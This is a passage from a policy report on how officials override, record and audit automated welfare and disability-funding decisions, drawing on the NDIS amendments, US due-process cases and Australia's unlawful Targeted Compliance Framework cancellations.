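| Income | $600 | $300 |
| Income above $200 | $400 | $100 |
| Half of that | $200 | $50 |
| Payment | $200 | $350 |

If the tool scores needs, the officer would have to see how many points each answer earned and how far the total was from the next level. She would also need to know what the software left out, because a hospital letter scanned into the file may never have entered the calculation.

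The officer first works out the payment by hand from the recorded figures. If she got anything other than $200, the code would probably have departed from the rule, and other people would have the same problem. She gets $200, so she checks the facts. Two payslips for $300 could both be genuine if Rosa had worked at two sites for the same company, but they carry the same number and her bank statement shows one deposit.

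If the facts and the arithmetic had both been right, the officer could only have doubted whether the rule suited Rosa, and she would have had to apply the payment formula anyway. In a needs assessment, the officer would next ask whether the law lets her depart from the result.

She should finish checking the calculation after she finds the duplicate. The same bank statement might show wages from a second employer that Rosa never reported, and an officer who fixed only the payslip would then replace one wrong payment with another.

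### Correcting the record and replacing the decision

Rosa's case needs both an input correction and a substituted decision. Removing the duplicate payslip corrects her future payments, but the decision to pay her $200 still stands for the three fortnights that have passed. The officer sets that decision aside, substitutes $350 from the date it took effect, and pays $450 in arrears, which is $150 for each fortnight.

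Correcting the record would be enough if the law let the software recalculate past fortnights and treated the new result as replacing the old one.

To raise Rosa's payment, the officer needs evidence that makes an income of $300 more likely than not. The matching payslip numbers and the single deposit are more than enough. A letter from the employer would add very little, and Rosa would lose another $150 for each fortnight it took to arrive. The evidence should be independent of the disputed record. The bank recorded the deposit separately, but a fresh printout from the payroll system would repeat that system's mistake.

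A second officer doesn't need to approve this correction, because anyone can check it in a minute. A second officer should have to agree when:

- the change would leave the person worse off
- the officer is departing from the software's result on a matter of judgement, as Donna's delegate would
- the arrears are large, say over $5,000
- the first officer knows the claimant or made the entry that she is now correcting.

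The second officer should read the evidence and write down her own answer before seeing the first officer's. Otherwise she is likely to approve the first officer's answer, whatever it is. A favourable change should take effect provisionally if she has not replied within two working days.

Extra steps like these can discourage officers from overriding. In Poland, counsellors had to type a justification only if they changed a profile, so accepting it was easier. Once someone has raised a doubt, the officer should have to give a reason for keeping the result as well as for changing it.

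The case record should let a colleague who has never spoken to Rosa reconstruct the decision.

| What to record | Rosa's case |
|---|---|
| Automated result | $200 a fortnight from 2 March, under the rule then in force |
| What raised the doubt | Rosa's call on 7 April |
| Kind of error | Wrong data: one payslip counted twice |
| Evidence | Matching payslip numbers; bank statement with one deposit |
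| Substituted decision | $350 a fortnight from 2 March; $450 in arrears |
| Legal power | The section and delegation the officer relied on |
| Second officer | Not required |
| Change to the record | Second payslip marked as a duplicate |

The officer should keep the original data as well as the corrected data. If she deletes the second payslip, a reviewer will later see an income of $300 beside a payment of $200 and won't know where the $200 came from.

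### Stopping the software from undoing the change

The payroll system may send the same payslip again next week. If the software accepts it, Rosa's payment will return to $200. Marking the payslip number as a duplicate is safer than deleting the entry, because the software will then reject further copies. The officer should then run the calculation without issuing a payment, confirm that it gives $350, and check the next payment when it goes out.

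Locking Rosa's payment at $350 would also stop the reversal, but if her income really did rise to $600, the software would keep overpaying her by $150 a fortnight and she could end up in debt. With a data error, it is better to correct the disputed entry so that the software can still adjust the payment when new information arrives.

A decision based on judgement does need a lock. If a delegate moves Donna to level 5 although the software still calculates level 1, correcting her answers will not make the software calculate level 5. The system has to hold her at level 5 and send any new information to an officer. The lock should have a review date, so that she does not stay at the same level for years after her needs have changed.

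The officer also has to find out which other systems received the wrong figure. A debt system that still lists Rosa's income as $600 could treat her arrears as an overpayment and bill her for them. If the agency shared the figure with a housing office, her rent may have gone up too.

### The same figures in reverse

Now suppose Rosa correctly receives $350, and a data match with the tax office suggests she earns $600. If the match is right, she should receive $200, but nobody has confirmed it. The $600 figure could come from another duplicated payslip, someone with a similar name, or a single fortnight of holiday pay.

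The officer should stop the software from acting on the match, leave Rosa's payment at $350 and ask her about the match. If the inquiry takes two fortnights and the match is right, the agency will have overpaid her by $300, which it can recover in instalments. If the agency cuts her payment first and the match is wrong, she will have gone without $300 that she may have needed for rent, and repaying her later will not get her flat back if she has lost it.

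Continuing payments can do less harm than cutting them first, even when it puts more money in the wrong place. Suppose the agency receives 100 such matches and 60 are right. Continuing everyone's payment for two fortnights wrongly pays out $18,000, while cutting everyone's payment wrongly withholds $12,000. If a dollar wrongly withheld does four times as much harm as a dollar wrongly paid, as in the earlier examples, cutting first does $48,000 worth of harm, compared with $18,000 for continuing. Asking Rosa for a payslip also takes little effort, and a confirmed match is a much better basis for a reduction than an unconfirmed one.

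If Rosa doesn't answer, that doesn't prove she earns $600, since she may be in hospital or have moved house. The officer should try to reach her another way and, if the law allows it, ask the employer.

If the employer and the bank records both confirm an income of $600, the agency has clear grounds to reduce her payment to $200. What happens to the money she has already received depends on why the agency had the wrong figure:

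- If Rosa's income rose four fortnights before the match and she knew she had to report it but didn't, the reduction applies from the date of the rise. With two more fortnights for the inquiry, she owes six times $150, or $900.
- If she reported the rise and the agency failed to enter it, the lower payment starts after a period of notice and she owes nothing.
- If the $600 was one fortnight's holiday pay, the agency adjusts that fortnight and leaves the rest alone.

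### Notice and reasons that a person can check

Rosa needs to know that software set her payment, that an officer changed it, and why. In the original case, where the officer raised her payment, a letter like this would do:

> On 2 March a computer program set your payment at $200 a fortnight. It counted one payslip twice and used an income of $600. An officer has checked the payslip and changed your payment to $350. We calculated this as $400 less half of the $100 you earned above $200. We owe you $450 for three fortnights. If any of these figures is wrong, you can call us or ask for a review within 13 weeks.

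Rosa can find a mistake by checking this letter against her payslip and redoing the arithmetic by hand. A letter that said only "your income affects your rate" would give her nothing to check. For needs assessments, the person should receive the recorded answers, the points for each and the score required for the next level. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) proposed that agencies give reasons in plain English and a technical explanation on request. Rosa will probably want only the plain reasons, but an advocate with twenty clients like her may need both.

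Australia's disability support scheme, the NDIS, now has a narrower duty. The 2026 bill on automating its decisions became law on 20 August, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. Under section 59E, when a computer program makes a decision, any notice of that decision already required by law must disclose this. According to Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the decision remains valid even if the agency omits the disclosure, because cancelling it over a clerical slip would be disruptive. The memorandum describes no duty to tell people that a human later changed the result.

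It would be foolish to cancel someone's funding because a letter omitted a sentence. A better penalty would be to start the time limit for a review only when the person receives a proper notice. The agency would then have a reason to get its letters right, and the person would lose nothing if it made a mistake.

When a decision may leave Rosa worse off, she needs a letter before the officer makes it. The letter should name the employer and the fortnights in the data match, give the $600 figure, and show how her payment would change. She should be able to reply by phone, because some people on benefits cannot easily write a persuasive letter.

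The NDIS Act will require something similar for debts. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency will have to tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a reply, and then explain any decision to recover the debt. The agency will also be able to waive debts of less than $500, up from $200, if they are not worth the cost of recovery. A $300 overpayment like the one during Rosa's inquiry would fall below the new limit.

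### Hearings before a benefit stops

*Goldberg v Kelly*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1970, is the best-known ruling on whether payments must continue until the person has had a hearing. New York City stopped a recipient's welfare after a caseworker and a supervisor agreed that the recipient was ineligible. Recipients got seven days' notice and could submit a written statement, but could appear in person only at a hearing after the money had stopped. Officials ended one man's payments because, they said, he had refused treatment for drug addiction. He said he didn't use drugs, and the city restored his payments the day after he sued.

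The Court held by five votes to three that the Constitution requires a hearing before the agency stops welfare payments. The recipient must receive notice with reasons and be able to speak, present evidence and question witnesses against her. She may bring a lawyer, though the state need not provide one. An impartial official must then decide on the evidence from the hearing and explain the decision. The majority's main reason was that someone who wrongly loses welfare may have nothing to live on while she tries to get it back.

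Justice Black predicted in dissent that governments would respond by investigating people much more thoroughly before paying them. That is a real risk, since an agency that can't easily stop a payment has a reason to delay starting it. He also pointed out that few ineligible recipients could repay what they received while they waited.

Six years later, *Mathews v Eldridge* limited the ruling. George Eldridge received disability benefits under an insurance scheme for workers. The agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained medical reports and told him by letter that it thought his disability had ended. He disagreed in writing, and the agency stopped his benefits before any hearing. The Court held by six votes to two that this was lawful, and set out three things to weigh:

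1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much a further safeguard would help
3. what the safeguard would cost the government, in money and in work.

Eldridge's benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court thought that people who lost them were less likely to be destitute. It also thought doctors' reports were more reliable, and easier to answer in writing, than the disputed personal facts in welfare cases. If he won his later hearing, he would receive full arrears. The point about destitution looks weak in his own case. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the family had lost their home and furniture, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

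*Mathews* did not overrule *Goldberg*. In America, Rosa would still have a strong claim to a hearing before her benefit was reduced, because it depends on her income. But the three considerations in *Mathews* are useful for deciding what sort of hearing an agency should offer where the Constitution doesn't dictate one. A payslip will usually settle a dispute about wages, so an oral hearing adds little. If the dispute is about whether Rosa's former partner has moved back in, the officer has to decide whom to believe, and should hear Rosa in person.

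Asking only about income is not enough in home care cases. A woman with savings might still be unable to pay someone to shower her tomorrow if the agency cuts her care today, and back payments a year later won't make up for the showers she missed. People like her need the same protection before a reduction as people who live on welfare.

Australian law also generally requires officials to let people respond to damaging information before acting on it. In *Kioa v West* (1985), the High Court set aside deportation orders because an official had considered an allegation about a man without letting him answer it. That principle does not guarantee continued payment during an appeal. Social security law lets the Secretary continue some payments during a review, but does not give everyone a right to them.

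A person who appeals against a reduction should be able to keep her existing payment until the first independent decision if she asks promptly. She should also be able to decline this, because she may have to repay the money if she loses. Continuing payment through every later appeal would be harder to justify, since it would reward people for prolonging a hopeless case.

### Review that can only run the tool again

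Merits review is the last protection, and its value depends on what the reviewer can change. A reviewer who could only correct the data and rerun the software could still help Rosa, because she would then get $350. But if Donna's recorded answers were true, that reviewer would have nothing to correct, and Donna would stay on level 1.

Repeating the assessment can change the answers, but because assessors differ, nobody can tell whether a higher second score reflects a corrected mistake or a more generous assessor. Requiring the reviewer to name each wrong answer and the evidence against it can reduce this problem.

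Chaney claimed in March 2026 that NDIS participants would face this kind of review. She wrote that even the Administrative Review Tribunal, the federal merits review body, could only have the agency reassess the person and enter the new information into the tool, and that no human could change the result at any stage. The claim followed press reports about a staff briefing. Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS* relays a report in The Guardian that staff could not amend computer-generated plans. The agency replied that trained staff would approve every plan. Both could be true, because officials may have to approve figures they cannot change.

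Under the new system, which begins on 1 April 2027, an assessor will examine a participant's support needs and write a report. A set method will then turn those needs into a total budget. Section 32K of the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Act 2013* (2013), as it stood in November 2025, required officials to work out the amount by applying the report under that method. The 2026 amendments keep the method compulsory but let it use information from outside the report.

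The government describes a broader role for the tribunal than Chaney does. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026), a reviewer or the tribunal can consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the official applied the method correctly. Either can also consider how long each funding period lasts, who manages the money and what restrictions apply to spending it. The tribunal has the same powers as the original decision-maker, so it can arrange a replacement assessment and decide the budget itself, instead of only sending the case back.

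Chaney was therefore wrong that the tribunal can only order another run of the tool. If an official had applied the method incorrectly, the tribunal could correct the budget without a new assessment. But she was right about the most important problem. If the assessment is accurate and the official has followed the method, the tribunal apparently cannot award a different amount on the ground that the method suits the person badly.

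Under the 2026 amendments, the method may cap funding for a type of support, and may set the amount below what the support costs. If it capped home modifications at $30,000, and a man who uses a wheelchair needed a ramp and a new bathroom costing $45,000, the tribunal could accept all his evidence and still be unable to approve more than $30,000. Under the older plans, it could decide whether a particular support was reasonable and necessary for him.

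The Act also allows only agency staff, consultants the agency engages, and people the rules authorise to carry out a replacement assessment. A participant could use a report from her own occupational therapist to argue that the first assessment was wrong, but the tribunal could not treat that report as the replacement unless the rules allowed the therapist to assess her.

The rules will also specify which other information an assessor must consider or ignore. The government removed assessors' broad discretion to use anything in the agency's records after people objected that those records might contain irrelevant or incorrect information. This is a sensible protection against old mistakes, provided the rules do not also exclude accurate evidence. PWDA (2026), an organisation run by people with disabilities, complained in March that the government had not clearly explained how replacement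 assessments would work.

A replacement assessment can reduce a person's recorded support needs as well as increase them, which may deter people from asking for one. To avoid this, the agency could let the person keep the original result if the second is lower, unless the agency has clear grounds for a reduction.

### Who can correct the NDIS computer

Section 59B of the amended Act lets the NDIS agency's chief executive replace a computer's decision that is "not correct or preferable", but this power does not currently cover the new budgets. It applies to decisions that the Act allows a computer to make, which at present concern the payment of claims and parts of the older plans. The government left the new budget provisions off the list of such decisions because it had not yet worked out how far to automate them. A minister can add them later by an instrument that either house of Parliament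 can reject.

Because the provisions are not on the list, an official still has to make the budget decision, though the method determines the amount, and section 59B does not let the chief executive replace that decision. Adding the provisions to the list would not solve the problem on its own, because the chief executive would still have to follow the method.

The power to substitute a decision is hard to use for claims. According to the memorandum, the chief executive may not delegate any of the powers over automation, which appear to include this one. The agency processes about 660,000 claims a day. If one in 10,000 needed a substituted decision, the chief executive would have to make 66 of them personally every day. Officials can correct some mistakes in other ways, such as asking a provider to resubmit a claim. But the memorandum directs participants who think the computer has made an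 error to the agency's complaints process, which is a poor replacement for a right to apply for a new decision.

The date of effect could also hurt people. A substituted decision normally applies from the date of the computer's decision unless the chief executive chooses another date. This works well when the new decision is more favourable. If it is less favourable and the chief executive does not choose a later date, the person could owe money for a period when she did nothing wrong. The default should apply only to favourable changes.

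### The government's reasons

The government says officials have had no standard way to collect information about people's support needs, which has led to inconsistent decisions and more tribunal disputes. It also says the present process is slow, difficult and costly. A single assessment and a published method should give people with similar needs more similar budgets and make it easier to see why two budgets differ.

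There is a good argument for extending this consistency to appeals. If a tribunal can award extra money whenever it thinks a budget is too small, people with lawyers and persuasive medical reports will tend to get more than people with the same needs who never appeal. The agency would also find it harder to control spending, and the government wants to cut the scheme's annual growth to 5 or 6 per cent or lower.

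But the tribunal must still be able to help people with unusual needs when the method suits them badly. Parliament could give it the same limited power suggested earlier for officers, to depart from the method because of a specific fact about the person that the method leaves out. The tribunal would have to explain how that fact affects the cost of the support. For example, the man who uses a wheelchair might show that his house stands on a steep slope and that no ramp within the cap would be safe. A neighbour who just wanted a better bathroom could not use his case to get one.

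## Recording, auditing and learning from overrides

The case record in the previous section lets a reviewer reconstruct what an officer did for Rosa. An agency that makes 200,000 decisions a year also has to find out whether overrides improve its decisions and which software faults officers keep running into. Nobody can read thousands of case notes, so each override should also have a short record in fields that a computer can count.

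### The override record

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Automated result, with the version of the rules | Which results do officers change, and did an update to the software make this more common? |
| Substituted result | How far do officers move people: one level, or four? |
| Direction | Are officers raising benefits or cutting them? |
| Kind of error, and the fact or rule at fault | Should someone correct a record, repair the code or change the rules? |
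| Evidence | Could the officer defend her reason if someone challenged it? |
| Officer and office | Do similar cases get similar treatment? |
| Time taken | Do officers have long enough to find a mistake? |
| Later review outcome | Was the override right, as far as anyone has checked? |

The kind of error is the most important detail to record for repairs. The officer should choose it from a short list (wrong data, wrongly coded law, a rule that misses this person's circumstances, a poor prediction) and then name the specific fact or rule, because an entry of "wrong data" alone would not lead anyone to Rosa's duplicate payslip. If officers choose "other" in more than about a tenth of cases, the list needs new entries.

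Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss appointments and other tasks, shows how useful such reasons can be. Private employment service providers report the failures, and the government agency Services Australia investigates the more serious reports. It investigated 18,170 of these between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27 per cent, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). In 21 per cent of rejections, the jobseeker had a medical condition. In another 21 per cent, the jobseeker was confused about the requirement and, for example, turned up on the wrong day. In 7 per cent, there had been no failure. Clearer appointment letters might prevent much of the confusion, but they would not stop providers from reporting failures that never happened. Services Australia was correcting reports made by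 people, but an agency could sort overrides of software in the same way.

Officers should also record the cases in which they considered an override and decided against it. Otherwise, an office where officers think hard and usually agree with the software will look the same in the records as one where nobody checks. The agency should also count input corrections that change the outcome, since an officer may have changed the input in order to override the decision.

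The field for later review needs a separate "not reviewed" entry. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the compliance framework, rates its employment service providers "moderate" when it has too little data to assess them. The Ombudsman warned that this could encourage weak providers to withhold evidence, and recommended "not assessed" instead. An agency would make a similar mistake if it treated every unreviewed override as correct, because an office whose claimants never appeal would get a perfect score.

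### How the office-wide measures mislead

The override rate is the share of an office's automated decisions that its officers override. A low rate may mean that the software is nearly always right, or that officers are afraid to object. In an invented example, two offices each handle 2,000 yes-or-no decisions and override 100, a rate of 5 per cent.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong automated decisions | 60 | 300 |
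| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 90 |
| Errors introduced | 70 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 210 |
| Wrong decisions afterwards | 100 | 220 |
| Overrides in the claimant's favour | 95 | 50 |
| Overrides reversed on appeal | 1 | 4 |

Northside's officers override too freely and leave more wrong decisions than they started with, so Northside needs to restrain them. Southside's officers are nearly always right when they override but catch fewer than a third of the errors, perhaps because they are short of time or afraid of their manager. They need encouragement to override more often, and someone needs to find out why the software works so badly for Southside's claimants.

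A manager who saw only the override rates would treat the two offices alike. Appeals would mislead her further, because Northside's overrides are mostly favourable and rarely lead to appeals. She would have to compare a random sample of cases with reference decisions to learn how many errors there were.

The share of overrides in each direction should also be compared with the software's errors. If nine out of ten of those errors are wrongful refusals, good officers will mostly turn refusals into grants, so Northside's 95 per cent share of favourable overrides is not necessarily a sign of generosity. Where the law allows only favourable overrides, the share is always 100 per cent and therefore uninformative.

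Differences between officers' override rates are partly due to chance. An officer who overrides 5 per cent of cases on average will record about 10 overrides in a period with 200 cases, but could easily record anywhere from 4 to 16. Among 40 officers with identical habits, about two would fall outside that range. Some officers also receive harder cases than others, so comparing their rates is fair only if the office allocates cases more or less at random.

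Override rates are even harder to compare between groups of claimants, because officers can override equally often in two groups while correcting a smaller share of the errors in one. Suppose the software is wrong for 10 in every 100 English speakers and 20 in every 100 people who need an interpreter, and officers override eight results per 100 in each group, all of them rightly. Both override rates are 8 per cent, but officers have corrected 80 per cent of the errors for English speakers and only 40 per cent for people who need an interpreter. Some of the studies described earlier found officers favouring particular groups, so an agency should check the share of errors corrected in each group as well as the override rate.

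The last measure is the share of overrides that reviewers uphold. It depends on who appeals, and it can fall because new facts come to light. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia assessed whether 3,820 jobseekers could meet the requirements their providers had settled, and found that 51 per cent could not. In about 60 per cent of those cases, the main reason was something the jobseeker had only just disclosed. Some providers had probably failed to ask or to record the answer, but others may have had no way of knowing. The Ombudsman could not tell what DEWR did with figures like these, and recommended that DEWR tell providers when their decisions are overturned. Officers also need to be told when their overrides fail on review.

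### When overrides should lead to a repair

A single override should sometimes lead the agency to search for others with the same problem. If an officer shows that the code misstates the law, waiting for more overrides only means that more people are affected. The same is true of bad data from a shared source. After correcting Rosa's record, the agency could search for repeated payslip numbers from her employer and might find 140 of her colleagues in the same position.

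A single override is much weaker evidence of a fault when the officer's reason is that a rule misses something or that a prediction was poor. For these overrides, the agency could set a trigger, such as five in three months that name the same fact. When the trigger is reached, blind reviewers would decide a random sample of cases in which that fact is present. The trigger should be low, because most people affected by a fault never persuade an officer to act. If a fault affects 2,000 people and one in 50 of them gets an override, the agency will see 40 overrides while 1,960 people still have the wrong result.

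Once reviewers have confirmed a fault, the agency should take these steps:

1. Stop the software from making decisions of that kind, or send them to officers.
2. Repair the rule and test it on cases whose correct answers are already known.
3. Search by rule, version and date for everyone affected, including people who never complained and people who have left the programme.
4. Correct their decisions without making them apply. Anyone who would lose by the correction keeps the protection of the clear grounds rule.
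5. Check that overrides for that reason then fall. If they don't, the repair has failed.

Overrides will not reveal a fault that officers share with the software, or one they have no chance to override. The compliance framework had a fault of both kinds.

### The income support cancellations of 2022 to 2024

Under the framework, jobseekers receive demerits when they miss a task without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether they can meet their requirements. Those it finds capable enter a "penalty zone", where a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and a second costs two weeks'. A third ends the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

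Until April 2022 the law said that the government "must" cancel the payment at that point. If an officer decided that the person had no reasonable excuse and recorded this, the computer cancelled the payment immediately. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an officer also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. The explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later that day. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that nobody had changed the computer, which went on cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded the failure.

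An officer took part in each of these cases, but the system did not let her spare anyone whose excuse she had rejected. An override log would have been empty, and a manager could easily have mistaken that for perfect agreement between officers and the software.

DEWR, which instructed the drafters of the amendment, thought the change would only bring the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording, which had never been designed to support automatic decisions. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting with DEWR as "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its work.

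Both agencies' quality checks missed the error. Services Australia looked for decisions that the law did not support, but it believed automatic cancellation was lawful. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested it against the law. Outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising DEWR on something else.

| Date | Event |
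|---|---|
| April 2022 | "Must" becomes "may" |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers raise the problem |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR's secretary pauses the cancellations |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman's office |
| 26 February 2025 | The secretary tells a Senate committee that 964 people may be affected |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR begins contacting them about compensation |

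The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused the cancellations in September 2023, but thought DEWR knew enough to do so by March 2024. That seems right. If the advice had turned out to be wrong, a pause would have meant paying some people for a few weeks longer than necessary. Continuing the cancellations meant that people already below the poverty line lost four weeks' income.

The agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. Another 45 people lost their payments after the pause, under a separate provision that DEWR did not pause until September 2024. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those whose payments were unlawfully cancelled but only 16 per cent of people using the employment service. The computer cancelled everyone's payment at the last step, so this gap does not show that officers were harsher to First Nations people there. It does suggest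 that something earlier in the process put them at far greater risk, and DEWR could have looked into that years sooner if it had tracked penalties by group.

The Ombudsman made seven recommendations, and DEWR accepted them all. He recommended that DEWR not resume the cancellations until its systems complied with the law, and that it issue the Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding safeguards that Parliament had required in 2022. He asked the two agencies to settle who checks automated systems when the law changes, train staff every year in using discretion, and keep checking that the framework follows the law. He also asked them to plan how to find and compensate people after large errors, and to fix harmful faults quickly and report them promptly to his office.

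DEWR had already found other faults, including two software errors that had kept 1,165 people in the penalty zone for too long. Repairing these caused another error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. According to ACOSS (2025), the national body for community welfare organisations, DEWR paused more types of penalty in March 2025 because of failures that affected over 10,000 people. The Ombudsman's second report cites an analysis in The Guardian that put the number of people with illegally cancelled payments above 300,000. This is not an official finding, but it shows that a search can identify many more victims than the first group.

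Compensation was slow and, in the Ombudsman's view, unfair. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received about $873,000, an average of roughly $1,445 each. DEWR at first decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion properly. A person whose payment an officer would have cancelled anyway arguably lost nothing, but nobody can reliably say, three years later, what an officer would have decided. The agencies were responsible for that uncertainty, so they should have paid in cases of doubt. The Ombudsman also criticised DEWR for expecting people to find old records to prove their losses.

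DEWR's *Principles of compensation* takes a more generous approach, in which DEWR invites anyone whose eligibility is in doubt to claim. They still have to claim, though, and DEWR only began sending invitations in October 2026. DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, says in his *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the discretionary cancellations are due to resume in early 2027, once safeguards are in place.

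### What the March 2025 guide asks for

In his guide to automated decisions, published five months before that report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman advised agencies to start from the legislation when testing a system, repeat the tests after every change, and monitor the system's decisions for as long as it runs. He also advised that the staff responsible for the policy lead tests on scenarios whose correct outcome they already know.

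Testing after every modification would not have caught the unlawful cancellations, because nobody had modified the software. An agency also needs to test whenever the law changes. The guide suggests linking each rule in the software to the section of the Act it comes from, so that when Parliament amends a section, staff can look up every rule that depends on it.

The Ombudsman recommends an audit trail that users cannot alter. It should show who created or changed a record, when, and what they changed, and who made the final decision and under what authority. When an officer uses discretion, the system should record her reasoning. Agencies should also be able to run old versions of their rules so they can recalculate past decisions after a repair. Before switching a system on, they should plan how to correct large errors.

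Agencies must obey the law that the guide describes, but the Ombudsman states that the items in its checklist "are not mandatory". The checklist also has no item on how often officers override, in which direction, or whether they are right, so an agency could follow all of it and never discover that it had an office like Northside.

Advice of this kind has been available since the guide first appeared in 2007, and the compliance framework began in 2018. Few agencies tell the public how they handle automation. In October 2025 the OAIC, Australia's information commissioner's office, searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed in the information they must publish that they automate decisions, and the office found no published policy or guideline on automated decisions at any of them. Some may have internal policies, and some may not use their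 authority, but outsiders cannot tell which. The Digital Protections Framework would bind employment services, but it was still a draft in late October 2026, four and a half years after Parliament required it.

### Quotas, manager approval and random audit

Monitoring overrides, as the health department planned to do for the IAT, can expose arbitrary ones. But officers who know their overrides are being counted may also avoid making justified ones.

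A quota is the crudest control. If head office capped overrides at 3 per cent, Northside and Southside would each have to make 40 fewer. Northside's decisions might improve, but about 36 of the 40 overrides lost at Southside would have been correct. A minimum would be no better, because officers who had found too few errors would have to invent some. Quotas are also legally risky, because an officer who refuses an override on the ground that she has reached her cap has not considered the person's case.

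Manager approval at least depends on the facts of the case. It stops some careless overrides, and a manager who sees every override may notice a recurring fault. But it causes delay, and an officer can avoid scrutiny by accepting whatever the software proposes. Even so, it doesn't always stop good overrides, as the child protection screeners in Allegheny County showed. Approval is best kept for cases that need a second officer anyway.

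Random audits create the best incentives if they cover accepted results as well as overrides. Suppose an officer is 70 per cent sure that the software is wrong and cares only about whether an auditor catches her in a mistake. If auditors check every override and no accepted results, she has a 30 per cent chance of being caught if she overrides and none if she accepts, so she will accept a result that is probably wrong. If auditors check a random 5 per cent of each, her risk is 1.5 per cent if she overrides and 3.5 per cent if she accepts, so she will override.

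More generally, let *p* be the probability that the software is wrong, *a* the share of overrides that auditors check, and *b* the share of accepted results they check. Overriding is the safer choice for the officer if

*a*(1 − *p*) < *bp*

which is the same as

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

When auditors check overrides and accepted software decisions at the same rate, the officer does best to override whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure that the software is wrong. Overriding above that level also improves accuracy, so her interests match the agency's. If auditors check overrides four times as often, she needs to be 80 per cent sure. That is too cautious for most overrides, but it suits those that reduce an award, because it equals the threshold for taking away an award in the earlier example.

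The accuracy test described earlier could discourage overrides if managers used it to judge individual officers. Reviewers examined 200 of 600 overrides but only 400 of 9,400 untouched decisions. This measures accuracy efficiently, but it makes a mistaken override more likely to be found than a mistake left untouched. An officer would need to be about 89 per cent sure that an automated decision was wrong before overriding it became less likely to be marked as an error than leaving it alone. The agency should remove officers' names from that sample and use it only to judge the office and the override power. For feedback to individuals, it should draw a separate sample in which every decision has the same chance of selection.

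How the agency responds to an audit's findings matters as much as how it picks the cases. Officers should have to explain any override they made without evidence. If an officer had good evidence but the reviewers disagreed with her, the agency should give her the reviewers' reasons and impose no penalty. Otherwise, she will stop overriding the software in difficult cases, where it most needs checking.
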